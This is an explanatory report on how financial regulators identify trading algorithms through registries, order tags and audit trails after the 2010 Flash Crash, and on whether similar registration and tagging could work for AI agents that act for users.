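# Registering and tagging AI agents on the model of algorithmic trading surveillance

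## What it means to make automated activity identifiable

Automated activity is identifiable when an outsider can find out which program acted, who ran it and for whom. Financial regulators have worked towards this for trading since the Flash Crash of May 2010, a sudden fall and recovery of US share prices that they struggled to reconstruct. They required codes on orders, lists of traders and programs, and records that follow an order across markets. Since 2024, researchers, companies and governments have proposed similar codes, lists and records for AI agents. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that acts in other systems, such as websites or email accounts, to carry out a task with limited supervision.

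### How an order reaches the market

An order to buy shares online goes to a broker, although buyers often assume that it goes straight to the stock exchange. *Executing an Order*, a guide on the investor website of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains that the broker then decides where to send it. The broker may choose the exchange that lists the share, another exchange, or a market maker, which is a firm that stands ready to buy or sell at publicly quoted prices. The broker's own firm may also fill the order from its inventory. An exchange or similar platform on which orders meet is called a trading venue.

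Orders from large investors go through more steps. *The Anatomy of Trading Algorithms* (Beason and Wahal, 2020) describes the usual path. A portfolio manager enters an order into one computer system, which may merge it with colleagues' orders for the same share. A second system sends the resulting order to a broker, whose program splits this "parent order" into many small "child orders" and sends them to various venues over minutes or hours, partly to make it harder for other traders to notice a large order. In data from one large brokerage firm for 2012 to 2016, 2.3 million parent orders were split into more than 300 million child orders, about 130 for each parent. The average parent order was for $287,000 worth of shares, to be traded over 84 minutes.

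Nearly all these messages use one format, the Financial Information Exchange (FIX) protocol, in which each detail of an order has a numbered field with the same meaning for every recipient. An authority that wants one more piece of information about an order can therefore require firms to put it in a numbered field.

The entry *algorithmic trading* in the rulebook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority gives the same definition as EU law. Trading is algorithmic if a computer algorithm sets individual parameters of an order, such as whether to place it, when, at what price, in what quantity or how to manage it afterwards, with little or no human intervention. The definition excludes systems that only choose the trading venue or process completed trades.

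The EU definition of algorithmic trading is broad. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) discusses borderline cases in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). A trader who approves every order before it goes out is still engaged in algorithmic trading if a program set the price or timing. A program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity is outside the definition, provided the trader then executes without an algorithm. ESMA says professional trading without algorithms is now the exception.

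High-frequency trading is a narrower category than algorithmic trading. The FCA's *high-frequency algorithmic trading technique* defines it by infrastructure that cuts delay (such as computers housed next to the exchange's), no human intervention in individual orders, and a high rate of messages. Under the British rule in Better Regulation's *Article 19 High frequency algorithmic trading technique*, one way to reach that rate is to send an average of two messages a second in a single share or other instrument. The programs that Beason and Wahal studied are algorithmic, but they work through an investor's order and then stop. High-frequency traders are a separate group, often on the other side of the trade.

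### What a broker's name leaves out

When US regulators decided to build a single database of orders, they were roughly in the position of someone who can see every order at a venue but can identify only the broker that handled it. The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), the rule that started the project, describes the problems this causes.

A large broker has many clients, and their combined orders form patterns that no single client produced. For example, one client might place big buy orders and cancel them while an unrelated client is selling. Under the broker's name, this looks like a familiar kind of manipulation, in which a trader fakes demand to sell at a better price. The SEC called such cases false positives. It is worse when a real manipulator's orders are missed, which can happen because they are mixed with the innocent orders of the broker's other clients. A client who trades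 through several brokers may also look like several unrelated clients, because each broker keeps its own customer records and may list the client under a different name. Regulators could ask the brokers who was behind an order, but full answers could take days or weeks.

Even the client's name would not show which program acted. ESMA wants supervisors to be able to link disorderly or abusive trading to a particular strategy, and finds this difficult when several algorithms run at once. Trading firms have a more urgent need to identify a program, because they may have to stop it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which governs firms that trade by algorithm, requires them to be able to withdraw their orders in an emergency. To do this, a firm must always know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for an order.

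### Registration, tagging, audit trails and disclosure

Regulators have four instruments for this, and it is easy to run them together.

Through registration, an authority learns which traders, algorithms or agents exist. The result is a registry, a maintained list that links identifiers to responsible persons and other facts. An identifier is a code that distinguishes one registrant from others and that somebody can look up. Under a 2011 rule, for instance, large traders in US shares must register with the SEC, which gives each one an identifier.

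A tag, or flag, is a field attached to a single order or action that identifies who or what produced it. An audit trail is a set of time-stamped records from which an investigator can reconstruct the whole course of an order, from its origin to its execution or cancellation. A disclosure rule requires someone to tell a counterparty or an authority that an algorithm or an AI agent is acting, such as a rule that a chatbot must say it is a machine.

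None of these can replace another. Even with a perfect registry of firms and their algorithms, a regulator could not tell which of them sent a particular order, because firms register once, not with each order. A tag on the order would identify the sender, but only if the regulator can look up what the tag refers to. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580* (2017), which lists the order records that trading venues must keep, allows up to 50 letters and digits for an algorithm's code. A supervisor cannot use a code such as "ALGO17" without a list that connects it to a program and to the person responsible for it.

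Even with the list, a tagged order is a single event, whereas manipulation usually involves a sequence of events. For example, a trader might place an order, change it and withdraw it before anyone can trade against it. The same regulation therefore requires venues to record the time of each such event and to number the events in case two have the same time. Without good tags, an accurate sequence shows the regulator exactly what was done but not who did it.

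Disclosure is more independent of the rest than it looks. European venues must keep client and algorithm codes available to the regulator, but the order-record rules don't require them to show those codes to the trader on the other side. A market can therefore let its regulator identify traders who remain anonymous to each other. With the chatbot, the user learns that a machine is talking but no authority is informed.

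### AI agents and the people behind them

*Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan's summary of a 2024 research paper, defines AI agents much as above, as AI systems that can pursue goals in the world under limited supervision. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, a term that also fits the client of a trading algorithm. Its operator is the company or person that runs it. With a commercial assistant, the customer is the principal and the company is the operator; someone who runs an agent on a home computer is both. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for the managers of public services and established businesses, adds that these terms do not determine who pays when something goes wrong.

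When Chan was writing, agents could make calendar entries and do basic web searches. As late as August 2026, Loosemore could still describe them as paying for things only at the margins, but that was soon out of date. Meta released its personal agent, Muse, on September 8, and by October 21 more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up, according to remarks its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made to analysts, reported by Osmonbekov (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. A quarter of those people used Muse every day. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was more than $200. OpenAI launched its competing agents, Dots, for Pro subscribers in September. It opened them to Plus subscribers worldwide on December 2, as announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

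### A share order and a plane ticket

Suppose a French insurance company wants to buy 50,000 shares and gives the order to a broker, whose algorithm splits it into smaller orders. For each of these that reaches a European trading venue, the venue must keep a record with dozens of possible fields. These include the broker's code and the insurer's, which is a 20-character identifier for legal entities. The record also holds the code of the algorithm responsible for execution, and the date and time in a format that allows for millionths of a second. The field for whoever at the broker made the investment decision stays blank, because the insurer made it.

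The record is incomplete. If the broker combines several clients' orders into one, a flag meaning "aggregated" replaces the client's code. The venue is also only required to record the broker's immediate client, even when that client is acting for somebody else. Still, the record gives a supervisor who notices something odd a place to start investigating.

An AI agent asked to book a flight can open the airline's website in the customer's own browser, where she is already logged in, and pay with her stored card. In such a case, Loosemore explains, the company may receive the same cookies, account identity and device signals that it would receive from the customer in person. Being logged out would not be much of an obstacle, since *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can now sign in to websites with passwords from the user's password manager.

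The record of her purchase has none of the share order's fields. The airline logs a name and a time, as it does for every sale, but it treats the purchase as the customer's own action. It doesn't record that a program acted for her, which program it was, who operated it, or the €200 limit. Even if the agent asked her to confirm before it paid, that would change little under ESMA's reasoning about traders who approve their orders, because the program still chose the flight and when to buy it.

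An undeclared agent carries no identifier and appears to others as an ordinary user. The term does not imply bad intent. Some agents that run in cloud browsers sign their requests, but an agent that works inside its user's own session may have no way to declare itself.

A fuller record of the purchase may well exist. Chan observes that companies that run agents for users tend to have access to all the agents' inputs and outputs, and could log them. But unlike US regulators in 2010, who at least knew which broker to call, the airline has no code to use in requesting those logs and no reason to suspect that there is anything to ask about.

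Identifying an AI agent hardly matters when it buys a single ticket, but it would matter if forty thousand agents from one operator all reacted to the same fare change by reserving and releasing seats on the same evening. Without identification, the airline would see only forty thousand customers with unusually similar habits. Chan thinks interactions between agents could create risks of this sort, and likens them to those already seen among high-frequency trading programs.

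### Whether the comparison holds

Adding a share order's fields to a plane ticket would not be enough, because those fields depend on how share trading is organised. A share order has to pass through firms such as brokers and exchanges, which need a licence to stay in business and can refuse orders that are not identified. The messages already have a common format. An order can only buy or sell, and its sender can only change or cancel it. AI agents book travel, dispute parking fines and fill in benefit applications, and the organisations they deal with share neither a regulator nor a form. If a user runs an agent on private hardware, there is also no separate operator to attach an identifier.

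According to Osmonbekov, Meta is working with Shopify, Walmart and others on a standard for dealings between personal agents and businesses' agents. Such a standard might do for purchases some of what FIX does for trading orders.

Identification may also not be the right goal. Loosemore would have organisations check an agent's credentials where it offers any, but also limit the action itself, with a spending cap or a fresh confirmation from the customer, because such limits work even when nobody can tell the agent from the person. That may be enough for one airline, but it would not show a public authority what agents are doing across thousands of airlines, banks and offices. The SEC wanted a similarly broad view of the stock market. However, a record of what agents do is largely a record of what their principals do, and Chan worries about how those who collect it might use it.

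Whether the trading model is worth copying therefore depends on which features of markets made tagging work there, and on whether the wider economy has those features or could acquire them without too great a burden.

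## The 2010 Flash Crash and the records regulators lacked

By the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US markets were unusually volatile and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, later reconstructed the afternoon in a joint report. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's account at length.

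The company's program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time, so it sold more when other traders bought and sold more. High-frequency traders were among its first buyers. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then aggressively sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

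By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. Duffy (2010), executive chairman of the company that owns the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-mini trades, described the last moments to a Senate committee. The price dropped 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second as several participants sold a total of 1,100 contracts. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

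Share prices had fallen along with the futures, and the main indices lost about 5% in five minutes. Many individual shares went on falling after the E-mini had turned, because sell orders kept arriving and few people were buying. Many were stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if a price falls to a set level. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Some shares that had traded at $30 or more moments earlier sold for a penny or less. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

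### Five months to reconstruct one afternoon

The two staffs published preliminary findings on May 18 and their final report on September 30, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. In May they could describe the crash but not explain it. They did not know whether buyers had disappeared first from the futures market or the share market. If they had left the futures market first, the crash had probably spread from there, and the fund's sale was a likelier cause.

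To find out, regulators had to rebuild the order book, the list of buy and sell orders waiting at each price, for every moment of the afternoon. The E-mini trades on a single electronic platform, and CFTC staff had analysed its full order book by early July. SEC staff needed nearly five months to do the same for shares. Even then, the SEC estimated that its staff had captured only 90% of the day's trades and orders.

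SEC staff tried to fill gaps in the exchanges' order-book data by combining several existing audit trails. But they could not reliably remove duplicate order records or put events from different sources in sequence, because the sources' clocks were not synchronized. They ended up using order-book data from four exchanges, which came to more than 5.3 billion records, and found that buyers had become scarce in the E-mini first.

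The audit trails fitted together badly because different bodies had built them for different parts of the market. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokers' self-regulatory body, had one for shares listed on Nasdaq. The New York Stock Exchange had another for its own listings, and the options exchanges kept theirs in various formats. FINRA extended its system to all listed shares after the crash, but the system still left out orders and trades on the exchanges. By 2012 it was rejecting almost 425,000 faulty reports a day, and FINRA usually could not start looking for suspicious patterns across firms until five business days after it received the data. If one broker reported sending an order and another did not report receiving it, neither broker corrected the record.

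These audit trails lacked customers' names, so regulators got them from "blue sheets", trading records that they requested from each broker separately. The blue sheets covered only completed trades, not cancelled orders, and gave the date of a trade but not the time. If a broker had filled several customers' orders together at an average price, the details of the individual trades were usually lost. Reconstructing one day's trading in one share could take hundreds of requests.

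To find out exactly when a customer had traded, an investigator had to match the blue sheets with an exchange's audit trail, and then with data from the broker's order system. This could take many months. Some investigators gave up and worked without the exact times.

### What account-level data could answer

Futures regulators had better records. For every E-mini trade, the CME gave the CFTC account identifiers for the buyer and seller, the time to the nearest second, and a number showing the trade's place in the sequence within that second. Kirilenko and his co-authors, who had all worked for the CFTC as staff or contractors, used these records to study the crash and the three days before it.

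More than 15,000 accounts traded the E-mini in those four days. None had a formal label such as "market maker", so the researchers sorted them by behaviour. They were looking for intermediaries, meaning traders who buy and sell all day without building up a large position. An account qualified if, over the three days before the crash:

- it traded at least 10 contracts on at least one day;
- its net position at the end of the day averaged no more than 5% of the number of contracts it had traded that day;
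- its position from minute to minute stayed close to its closing position, with a typical gap (the root mean square) that averaged no more than 0.5% of its daily volume.

The researchers called the 16 most active of these accounts High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. On an average day before the crash, 15 of the 16 were active and accounted for 34% of all trading volume. The 189 active Market Makers accounted for about 10%. Because the researchers had sorted the accounts using data from before May 6, they could test whether either group behaved differently when prices collapsed.

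For each second, they related the change in a group's holdings to the price change in that second and in each of the 20 seconds before it. As prices fell on May 6, this relationship changed for the Market Makers but stayed much the same for the High Frequency Traders, who had not suddenly switched strategies. But the High Frequency Traders had never been willing to hold much, and they never owned more than about 4,000 contracts. In the minutes before the crash, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought.

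The same data showed how these traders used their speed. On the days before the crash, they tended to buy the last contracts available at a price just before it rose. They did 34% of all the buying in which a trader accepts the best price on offer, but their share was 58% in the last 100 contracts before that price rose and 15% immediately afterwards.

The study became more cautious over time about whether high-frequency traders were to blame for the crash. In a draft, also called *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that these traders had not triggered it but that their responses had made it worse. The version a journal accepted in 2016 reports only that the traders' sale of about 2,000 contracts coincided with further price falls. Account identifiers could show who sold and when, but not how the price would have moved without those sales.

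A comparable study of shares would have been much harder. The SEC complained in 2012 that existing research could not precisely identify high-frequency traders. Several studies used Nasdaq's own classification, but they saw only trading on Nasdaq's exchanges, which by late 2010 handled about a third of the trading in Nasdaq-listed shares. For the E-mini, Kirilenko and his co-authors needed only a consistent identifier for each account, not a flag showing which orders came from a computer, because all the trading took place on one venue and the fast traders stood out by their behaviour.

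Their data had one large gap. It omitted orders that never produced a trade, so a trader who posted thousands of offers and cancelled them all would not have appeared in it.

### The Sarao case

Navinder Singh Sarao traded E-minis from his home in Hounslow, west London. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, he admitted using an automated program, among other techniques, to manipulate the market from at least January 2009 to at least April 2014. He pleaded guilty to two crimes, including spoofing, which means faking demand or supply with orders that the trader intends to cancel.

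The US government said that Sarao made $40 million trading E-minis between 2010 and 2014, including almost $900,000 on the day of the crash, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *U.K. trader linked to 2010 flash crash*. Some of the $40 million may have come from legal trades.

Identifying Sarao does not seem to have been difficult. Duffy told the Senate committee that more than 250 firms and 9,000 user IDs had been active on the exchange's platform during the hour of the crash, so the CME could count its users by individual login. Records of individual order messages also existed, and Kirilenko and his colleagues cite research from 2014 that used them. Someone at the exchange had noticed Sarao early on. The criminal complaint, as described in WNYC's *Trader Charged in Connection with Market 'Flash Crash'*, quotes an email he sent to a broker within weeks of the crash, boasting of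 his rude reply to an exchange official who had questioned some of his trades.

Yet prosecutors did not file that complaint until February 11, 2015, almost five years after the crash. The CFTC (2015) filed a civil case under seal on April 17 and made it public when British authorities arrested him four days later. He was extradited in November 2016 and pleaded guilty two days later. It is less clear who first recognised his trading as a systematic scheme, but he went on manipulating the market for nearly four years after the exchange had asked him about it. Stopping him required someone to examine the pattern in his cancelled orders and act on it. A better identifier would not have helped, since the exchange already knew whom to ask.

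The authorities alleged that he helped to cause the crash. According to FIA (2015), the futures industry's trade association, they said his orders had created a "substantial imbalance" in the E-mini order book and a false impression of supply and demand. It is plausible that he contributed, because buyers were scarce that day and a large volume of sell orders could have deterred some of those who remained. But he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, and neither depended on whether he had contributed to the crash.

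Economists have generally attributed the crash mainly to causes other than Sarao. Kirilenko and his colleagues finished the final version of their paper more than a year after his arrest, and they still treated the fund's sale as the trigger, as the joint report had. Other researchers they cite point to unusual trading in the hours before the crash, or to a breakdown in the normal link between the prices of the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index. Sarao spoofed the market for more than five years and it crashed like this only once, which is another reason to doubt that he was the main cause. His orders may still have contributed on a day when the market was already fragile. Measuring their effect would require knowing how everyone else's programs would have reacted without them, which order records cannot show.

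### The large trader rule

The SEC's first fix, Rule 13h-1, dealt with the blue sheets. The SEC adopted the rule in July 2011 to register large traders in US shares and listed options. *Large Trader Reporting* (SEC, 2011) defines a large trader as a person whose transactions reach 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a calendar month.

A large trader registers on Form 13H. It must then give its identification number to every broker it uses and identify all its accounts there, according to Deloitte's *SEC Adopts Large Trader Reporting Regime*. The broker attaches the number to those accounts. For any trade involving a large trader, certain brokers must also record the execution time and include it in the blue sheets along with the number. An investigator can then combine one trader's activity across several brokers. The information is confidential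 and exempt from freedom-of-information requests, according to Akin Gump's *SEC Adopts Large Trader Reporting Regime*.

The rule was simple because it added just two items to a system that brokers already had, but it kept that system's limits. The SEC still had to ask for the data, which covered only completed trades. The number identifies a trader, not a program. The rule also excludes futures, so it would not have put an identifier on the fund's E-mini sale or on any of Sarao's orders.

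Even these small changes took brokers longer than planned. In April 2012 the SEC gave them more time to adapt their systems, and it later cited the experience as evidence of the existing technology's limits.

### The decision to build a single audit trail

The SEC had proposed a far more ambitious system on May 26, 2010, less than three weeks after the crash. Exchanges and brokers would report every order in listed shares and options to one central database in real time. Each order would keep the same identifier from start to finish, and each customer would have a single identifier across all brokers.

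Most commenters supported the idea, but many objected to the cost and to real-time reporting. In the final version, the SEC moved the reporting deadline to 8 a.m. on the next trading day. It also dropped the single order identifier, provided that the database could link all the events in an order's life by other means. It kept the customer identifier and the requirement for synchronised clocks. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Adopts Rule for Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012) reports that commissioners adopted the rule by three votes to two on July 11, 2012, and that the dissenters objected to the changes from the original proposal.

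The SEC argued that with such a database its staff could have analysed the Flash Crash much faster. That is probably true of the share market, where the analysis had taken nearly five months. But the database would not cover futures, so regulators would still have to combine it with the CFTC's records to follow a crash that began in the E-mini. The vote only required the exchanges and FINRA to submit a plan for the database within 270 days of the rule's official publication.

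## Flags on every algorithmic order in Germany and the European Union

The American plan was to combine the records of many brokers and exchanges. German legislators took a narrower approach and required traders to mark every computer-generated order. The European Union later adopted its own version, which has applied across EU trading venues since January 2018.

Germany's parliament passed the High-Frequency Trading Act on February 28, 2013, according to *High-frequency trading* (2013) by BaFin, the country's financial regulator. The Act took effect on May 15, with a transition period for firms that now needed a licence (BaFin, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2013).

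Much of the Act amended older laws, and BaFin (2014) lists the changes. High-frequency traders had to apply for authorisation. Traders had to keep a reasonable ratio between the orders they sent and the trades they made, and the Act introduced a new rule on minimum tick size, the smallest amount by which a price can move. The Act added the duty to mark orders to the law on stock exchanges. Despite the Act's name, this duty covered all algorithmic trading, however slow. Supervisors could also demand details of a firm's algorithms, including their strategies and limits.

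The marking duty began on April 1 of the following year. According to Parsons in *Algo flagging looms large in Germany*, each algorithmic order needed a unique key that showed the entire decision process behind it, including any other algorithm involved. If one program forecast a price, another chose how many shares to buy and a third split up the order, the key had to show all three. Regulators and exchanges argued that algorithms had made abuse harder to spot. Firms worried about the rule's effect on performance and trading volumes.

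A week after the Act took effect, Flanagan (2013) wrote in *German HFT Rule Clarity Sought* that firms also wanted clearer rules and that US rule makers were studying the German approach.

### The European rules

The European Union's *Directive 2014/65/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), or MiFID II, sets out the basic duty in Article 48(10). An exchange must be able to tell from its members' flags which orders came from algorithmic trading, which algorithms created them and which people initiated them. The exchange must give this information to the regulator on request.

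The details go into two sets of records. Trading venues keep the first, which covers every order, including those that the venue rejects or the trader cancels. The venue must supply it to a regulator on request, in a standard format. The second set consists of transaction reports, which cover only completed trades. Investment firms send these to their national regulator without being asked, by the end of the working day after the trade.

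Order records and transaction reports use the same codes for algorithms. They can also share a code for the trade itself, so a supervisor who notices an odd transaction report can find the order behind it.

MiFID II also requires a firm to notify regulators that it trades by algorithm. The firm does not have to list its programs, which some other countries require, but a regulator can ask for a description of its strategies, limits and controls.

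The European Commission's rules also require these firms to test an algorithm before using it and again before a substantial update. For each material change to its trading software, a firm must record when the change was made, what it was, and who made and approved it. A supervisor who uses the code on an order to find the program behind it may need these records, because the firm may have rewritten the program since.

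### One code for the decision, another for the execution

Transaction reports have separate fields for the person or program that decided to buy or sell and the one that decided how to carry out the order. Either could be responsible for market abuse, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017), which sets out the contents of these reports. For instance, a trader could make a legitimate decision to sell a share, but the program that carries out the order could manipulate the price.

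Each field can hold the code of an algorithm or the identifier of a person. For a person, this is normally a national identification number. If none is available, the firm combines the person's date of birth with the first five letters of their first name and surname.

A firm fills in the investment-decision field only when it made the decision itself, either trading its own money or acting for a client who had given it discretion. The execution field covers the choice of venue or of another firm to receive the order, and other conditions of execution.

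The EU definition of algorithmic trading excludes programs that only choose a venue, but such a program still determines part of the execution, so its identifying code can appear in the execution field. Counting algorithm codes in transaction reports would therefore somewhat overstate the amount of algorithmic trading.

Each field holds only one answer. If a trader and two programs all influenced the execution, the firm names whichever was primarily responsible, using criteria it set in advance. This is much less information than the chain of decisions the German rule required, but it is much easier to record, and a supervisor who has one name can ask the firm for the others.

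Firms make up their own algorithm codes, but the regulation sets three conditions:

- every set of code or trading strategy that makes up an algorithm has a code of its own, whatever shares or markets it trades;
- the firm uses that code consistently for the algorithm, or for the version of it, to which it assigned the code;
- the code is unique over time, so a new program cannot inherit the code of an old one.

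It is less clear when a changed program becomes a new one. The conditions allow a separate code for each version but do not say how large a change makes a new version, so one firm could reasonably end up with three codes and another, with similar programs, three hundred. A supervisor would struggle to follow a program for a month if the firm adjusted one setting every morning and issued a new code each time. Keeping the old code through a complete rewrite would leave the supervisor unknowingly comparing two different programs.

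### Short codes and long codes

Trading firms want short order messages, and few would want to put a trader's national identification number in each one. They therefore send a short number with the order and give the venue a list linking each number to the full code or identifier. The order can trade with just the short number, and the venue uses the list to complete its records.

Trading software has to distinguish numbers that identify people from numbers that identify programs. The documentation page *MiFID II / MiFIR Flagging Requirements* describes how one system does this for a firm trading with its own money. The number, or short code, for each decision has a second field beside it, the qualifier, where the value 22 means that the number refers to an algorithm. If a trader chose the share but a program executed the order, the message contains the trader's short code for the decision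 and the algorithm's short code for the execution.

The arrangement keeps personal data out of the order message, but it adds another possible error, because a firm can send a valid short number that is paired with the wrong program in the list.

### An order with both codes

Suppose a trading firm in Hamburg is a member of a German exchange and trades with its own money. One of its programs decides to buy 2,000 shares in a carmaker, and a second program places the order. The firm has already given the exchange its list of codes. The codes in this example are invented.

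| Field | In the order message | In the exchange's record |
|---|---|---|
| Investment decision | 4107, qualifier 22 | REVERT-DE-07 |
| Execution | 5230, qualifier 22 | SLICER-3 |
| Client | none | blank |

The order arrives just after 9:14 a.m., and the exchange gives it an identification code that it keeps until it leaves the order book. The record also contains the firm's identifier, a code showing that the firm is trading for itself, and a field showing that the order is not part of a market-making strategy. That last field helps a supervisor avoid mistaking a market maker's constant price changes for manipulation.

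Eight hundred shares trade almost immediately. A fifth of a second later, SLICER-3 cancels the other 1,200. The exchange records the order's arrival, the trade and the cancellation as separate events, each with its own time and sequence number.

The firm sends BaFin a transaction report for the 800 shares by the end of the next working day. The report includes the price, both algorithm codes and the exchange's code for the trade. It does not cover the 1,200 shares that the firm never bought.

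A single cancellation is normal. If BaFin suspected SLICER-3 of faking demand, it would need the exchange's order records, because the reports would show only completed trades. American investigators had a similar problem with blue sheets. But BaFin could request all orders with SLICER-3's code without having to separate them from the firm's other activity. It could then check whether the program habitually placed large orders and withdrew them after a small trade in the other direction.

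The record would be less useful if the orders came from a client with direct electronic access, who sends orders to the exchange under a broker's membership. The exchange would record the broker as the sender and would also have the client's code. But the two algorithm fields cover only people and programs inside the member firm, so the client's own algorithm would be missing. The regulator might still find it in the client's transaction report, if the client has to file one.

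### How much high-frequency trading there was

Before the EU flags existed, ESMA's economists had to identify high-frequency trading by other means. In *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets*, Bouveret, Guillaumie and Aparicio Roqueiro (2014) measured it in two ways, using May 2013 data on 100 shares from nine EU countries.

ESMA first classified each firm by its main business, as either a high-frequency trader or not, and counted all of the firm's trading accordingly. On this basis, high-frequency trading made up 24% of the value traded, according to Mondo Visione's *ESMA Report Looks Into Extent Of HFT Activity In EU Equity Markets* (2014).

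The second measure was based on how long a firm's orders lasted, regardless of the type of firm. According to Markets Media, if the fastest 10% of a firm's changes and cancellations in a share took less than 100 milliseconds, all the firm's trading in that share counted as high-frequency. A firm could therefore be a high-frequency trader in one share and not in another. This measure raised the total to 43%.

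Most of the difference came from investment banks. The first measure left them out because trading fast is not their main business, though a large bank may have a very fast trading desk. The second measure probably counted too much, because it could include all of a bank's trading in a share even if the bank took minutes over most changes to its orders in that share. Bouveret and his co-authors therefore treated 24% as a lower bound and 43% as a likely upper bound.

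Fast traders accounted for a larger share of orders than of trades because they cancel so many orders. WatersTechnology's *HFT May Account for Three Quarters of European Equity Orders* led with the share of orders.

ESMA's first measure, which it called the "flag" approach, labelled whole firms, so it could not distinguish a bank's fast trading desk from a program at the same bank that slowly bought shares for a pension fund. A code on each order could distinguish them, provided the bank gave the two programs different codes.

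The study also found that high-frequency trading groups had an average of 9.1 separate identifiers. Counting each identifier as a different trader would have greatly overstated the number of competitors. Algorithm codes alone do not solve this, because a supervisor still has to know which firms belong to the same group.

Even an imperfect classification made further research possible. A later ESMA report, summarised in Next Finance's *Multi venue trading increases*, examined traders who post the same order on several venues and withdraw the spare copies once one has traded. High-frequency traders withdrew the copies immediately in 28% of cases, which was above average. Some of the shares that appeared to be on offer across Europe were therefore counted more than once.

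### Disputes over the definition

Remco Lenterman, who ran the trading firm IMC and chaired a European association of such firms, tweeted that the gap between 24% and 43% showed how "fruitless and foolish" it was for regulators to try to define high-frequency trading.

Lenterman had an obvious interest in the question, since a definition would decide which firms faced extra rules. The two results do not really contradict each other, because one measures how much specialist firms trade and the other measures how much trading involves firms that change their orders very fast. A regulator deciding whom to license may care about the first, while an exchange worried about sudden bursts of messages may care more about the second. Lenterman was right, though, that a legal threshold would treat similar firms differently.

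FIA described two of the options ESMA considered for defining high-frequency trading under MiFID II. Under the first, a firm with fast connections would qualify if it sent an average of two messages a second, or about 75,000 a day. The second compared how long a firm's changed and cancelled orders lasted with the median for the venue. Because the median moves with the market, the second option would have labelled some firms high-frequency even if every firm had slowed down. The final rules used message rates.

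Tagging avoids part of this dispute. The duty to identify an algorithm applies whether it sends two messages a second or two a day, so nobody has to decide whether it is fast before giving it a code. Researchers can later apply different speed tests to the same records.

### What a firm's own label can show

Algorithm codes let a supervisor follow one program within a firm and compare all the program's orders on a bad day with its orders from the week before. Kirilenko and his colleagues could only do this for whole accounts, and one account may contain the orders of several programs.

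The firm chooses the code, however, so the code means nothing outside the firm. If twenty firms used the same commercial software and a fault made them all sell at once, their records could contain twenty unrelated codes. A supervisor would have to ask each firm what software it was running to find the connection.

False labels are harder to deal with. A firm could attribute a program's orders to a human trader, either deliberately or because someone picked the wrong entry from the list. The order-lifetime test is still a useful check here. If the orders regularly disappeared within 100 milliseconds, the label would look suspicious, because people do not work that fast. The test would not catch a slow program under a trader's name, or a fast program under another fast program's name.

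Even a correct label cannot prove abuse. A trader who planned from the start to cancel an order and one who changed their mind when the price moved could leave records with identical codes, times and quantities. To tell them apart, an investigator would probably need a pattern over many orders, and perhaps the program's code or the trader's emails. The label helps the investigator know whose code and emails to request.

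### Errors and fines

Britain kept the European reporting rules when it left the EU, and its regulator, the FCA, has published some of the most useful evidence on their quality. *Improving the UK transaction reporting regime* (2026), which contains the FCA's final plans for changing the rules, describes persistent trouble with the code that identifies a trade on a venue. Venues supply the code inconsistently, and some firms then report it wrongly. In a sample from the second quarter of 2026, 87% of these codes matched, up from 83% a year earlier. The errors were concentrated among a subset of firms.

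Without a reliable trade code, a supervisor cannot easily be sure that the report identifying who traded and the order record showing what happened before the trade refer to the same trade.

Information about people causes different problems. When firms without their own reporting duty, mostly from abroad, trade on British venues, the venue has to report for them. It must identify the person who made each decision, although it has no authority over that person and can't easily check the details. The FCA found these details prone to error and concluded that having to hand them over might be keeping foreign firms away from British markets.

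Wrong algorithm codes may be harder to find than either of these. A computer can reject a blank field or a code that is too long, but a valid code for the wrong program passes these checks, and only somebody who knows which program was running can spot the error.

In March 2019 the FCA fined UBS £27.6 million for errors in about 136 million transaction reports and Goldman Sachs International £34.3 million for errors in about 220 million. Both firms' errors began in 2007 and ended in 2017, before algorithm codes became compulsory across the EU, so the fines are evidence of how seriously the FCA takes reporting in general. Charltons Quantum advises firms that poor reporting will still expose them to enforcement after the 2026 changes.

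Correcting old reports also costs money. Until August 2026, the FCA expected firms to correct reports going back five years when they found an error. It has since cut this to three years in most cases, and ESMA plans to do the same. The FCA did not want to shorten the period further, arguing that firms would have less reason to build accurate systems if they could leave mistakes uncorrected at little expense.

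### The cost of reporting and the plans to reduce it

The FCA estimates that firms spend £493 million a year on transaction reports under these rules. That figure covers all 65 fields, from the price to the branch that handled the order, and only two can contain an algorithm code. It excludes other work that tagging requires, such as keeping order records at venues and testing and documenting firms' programs.

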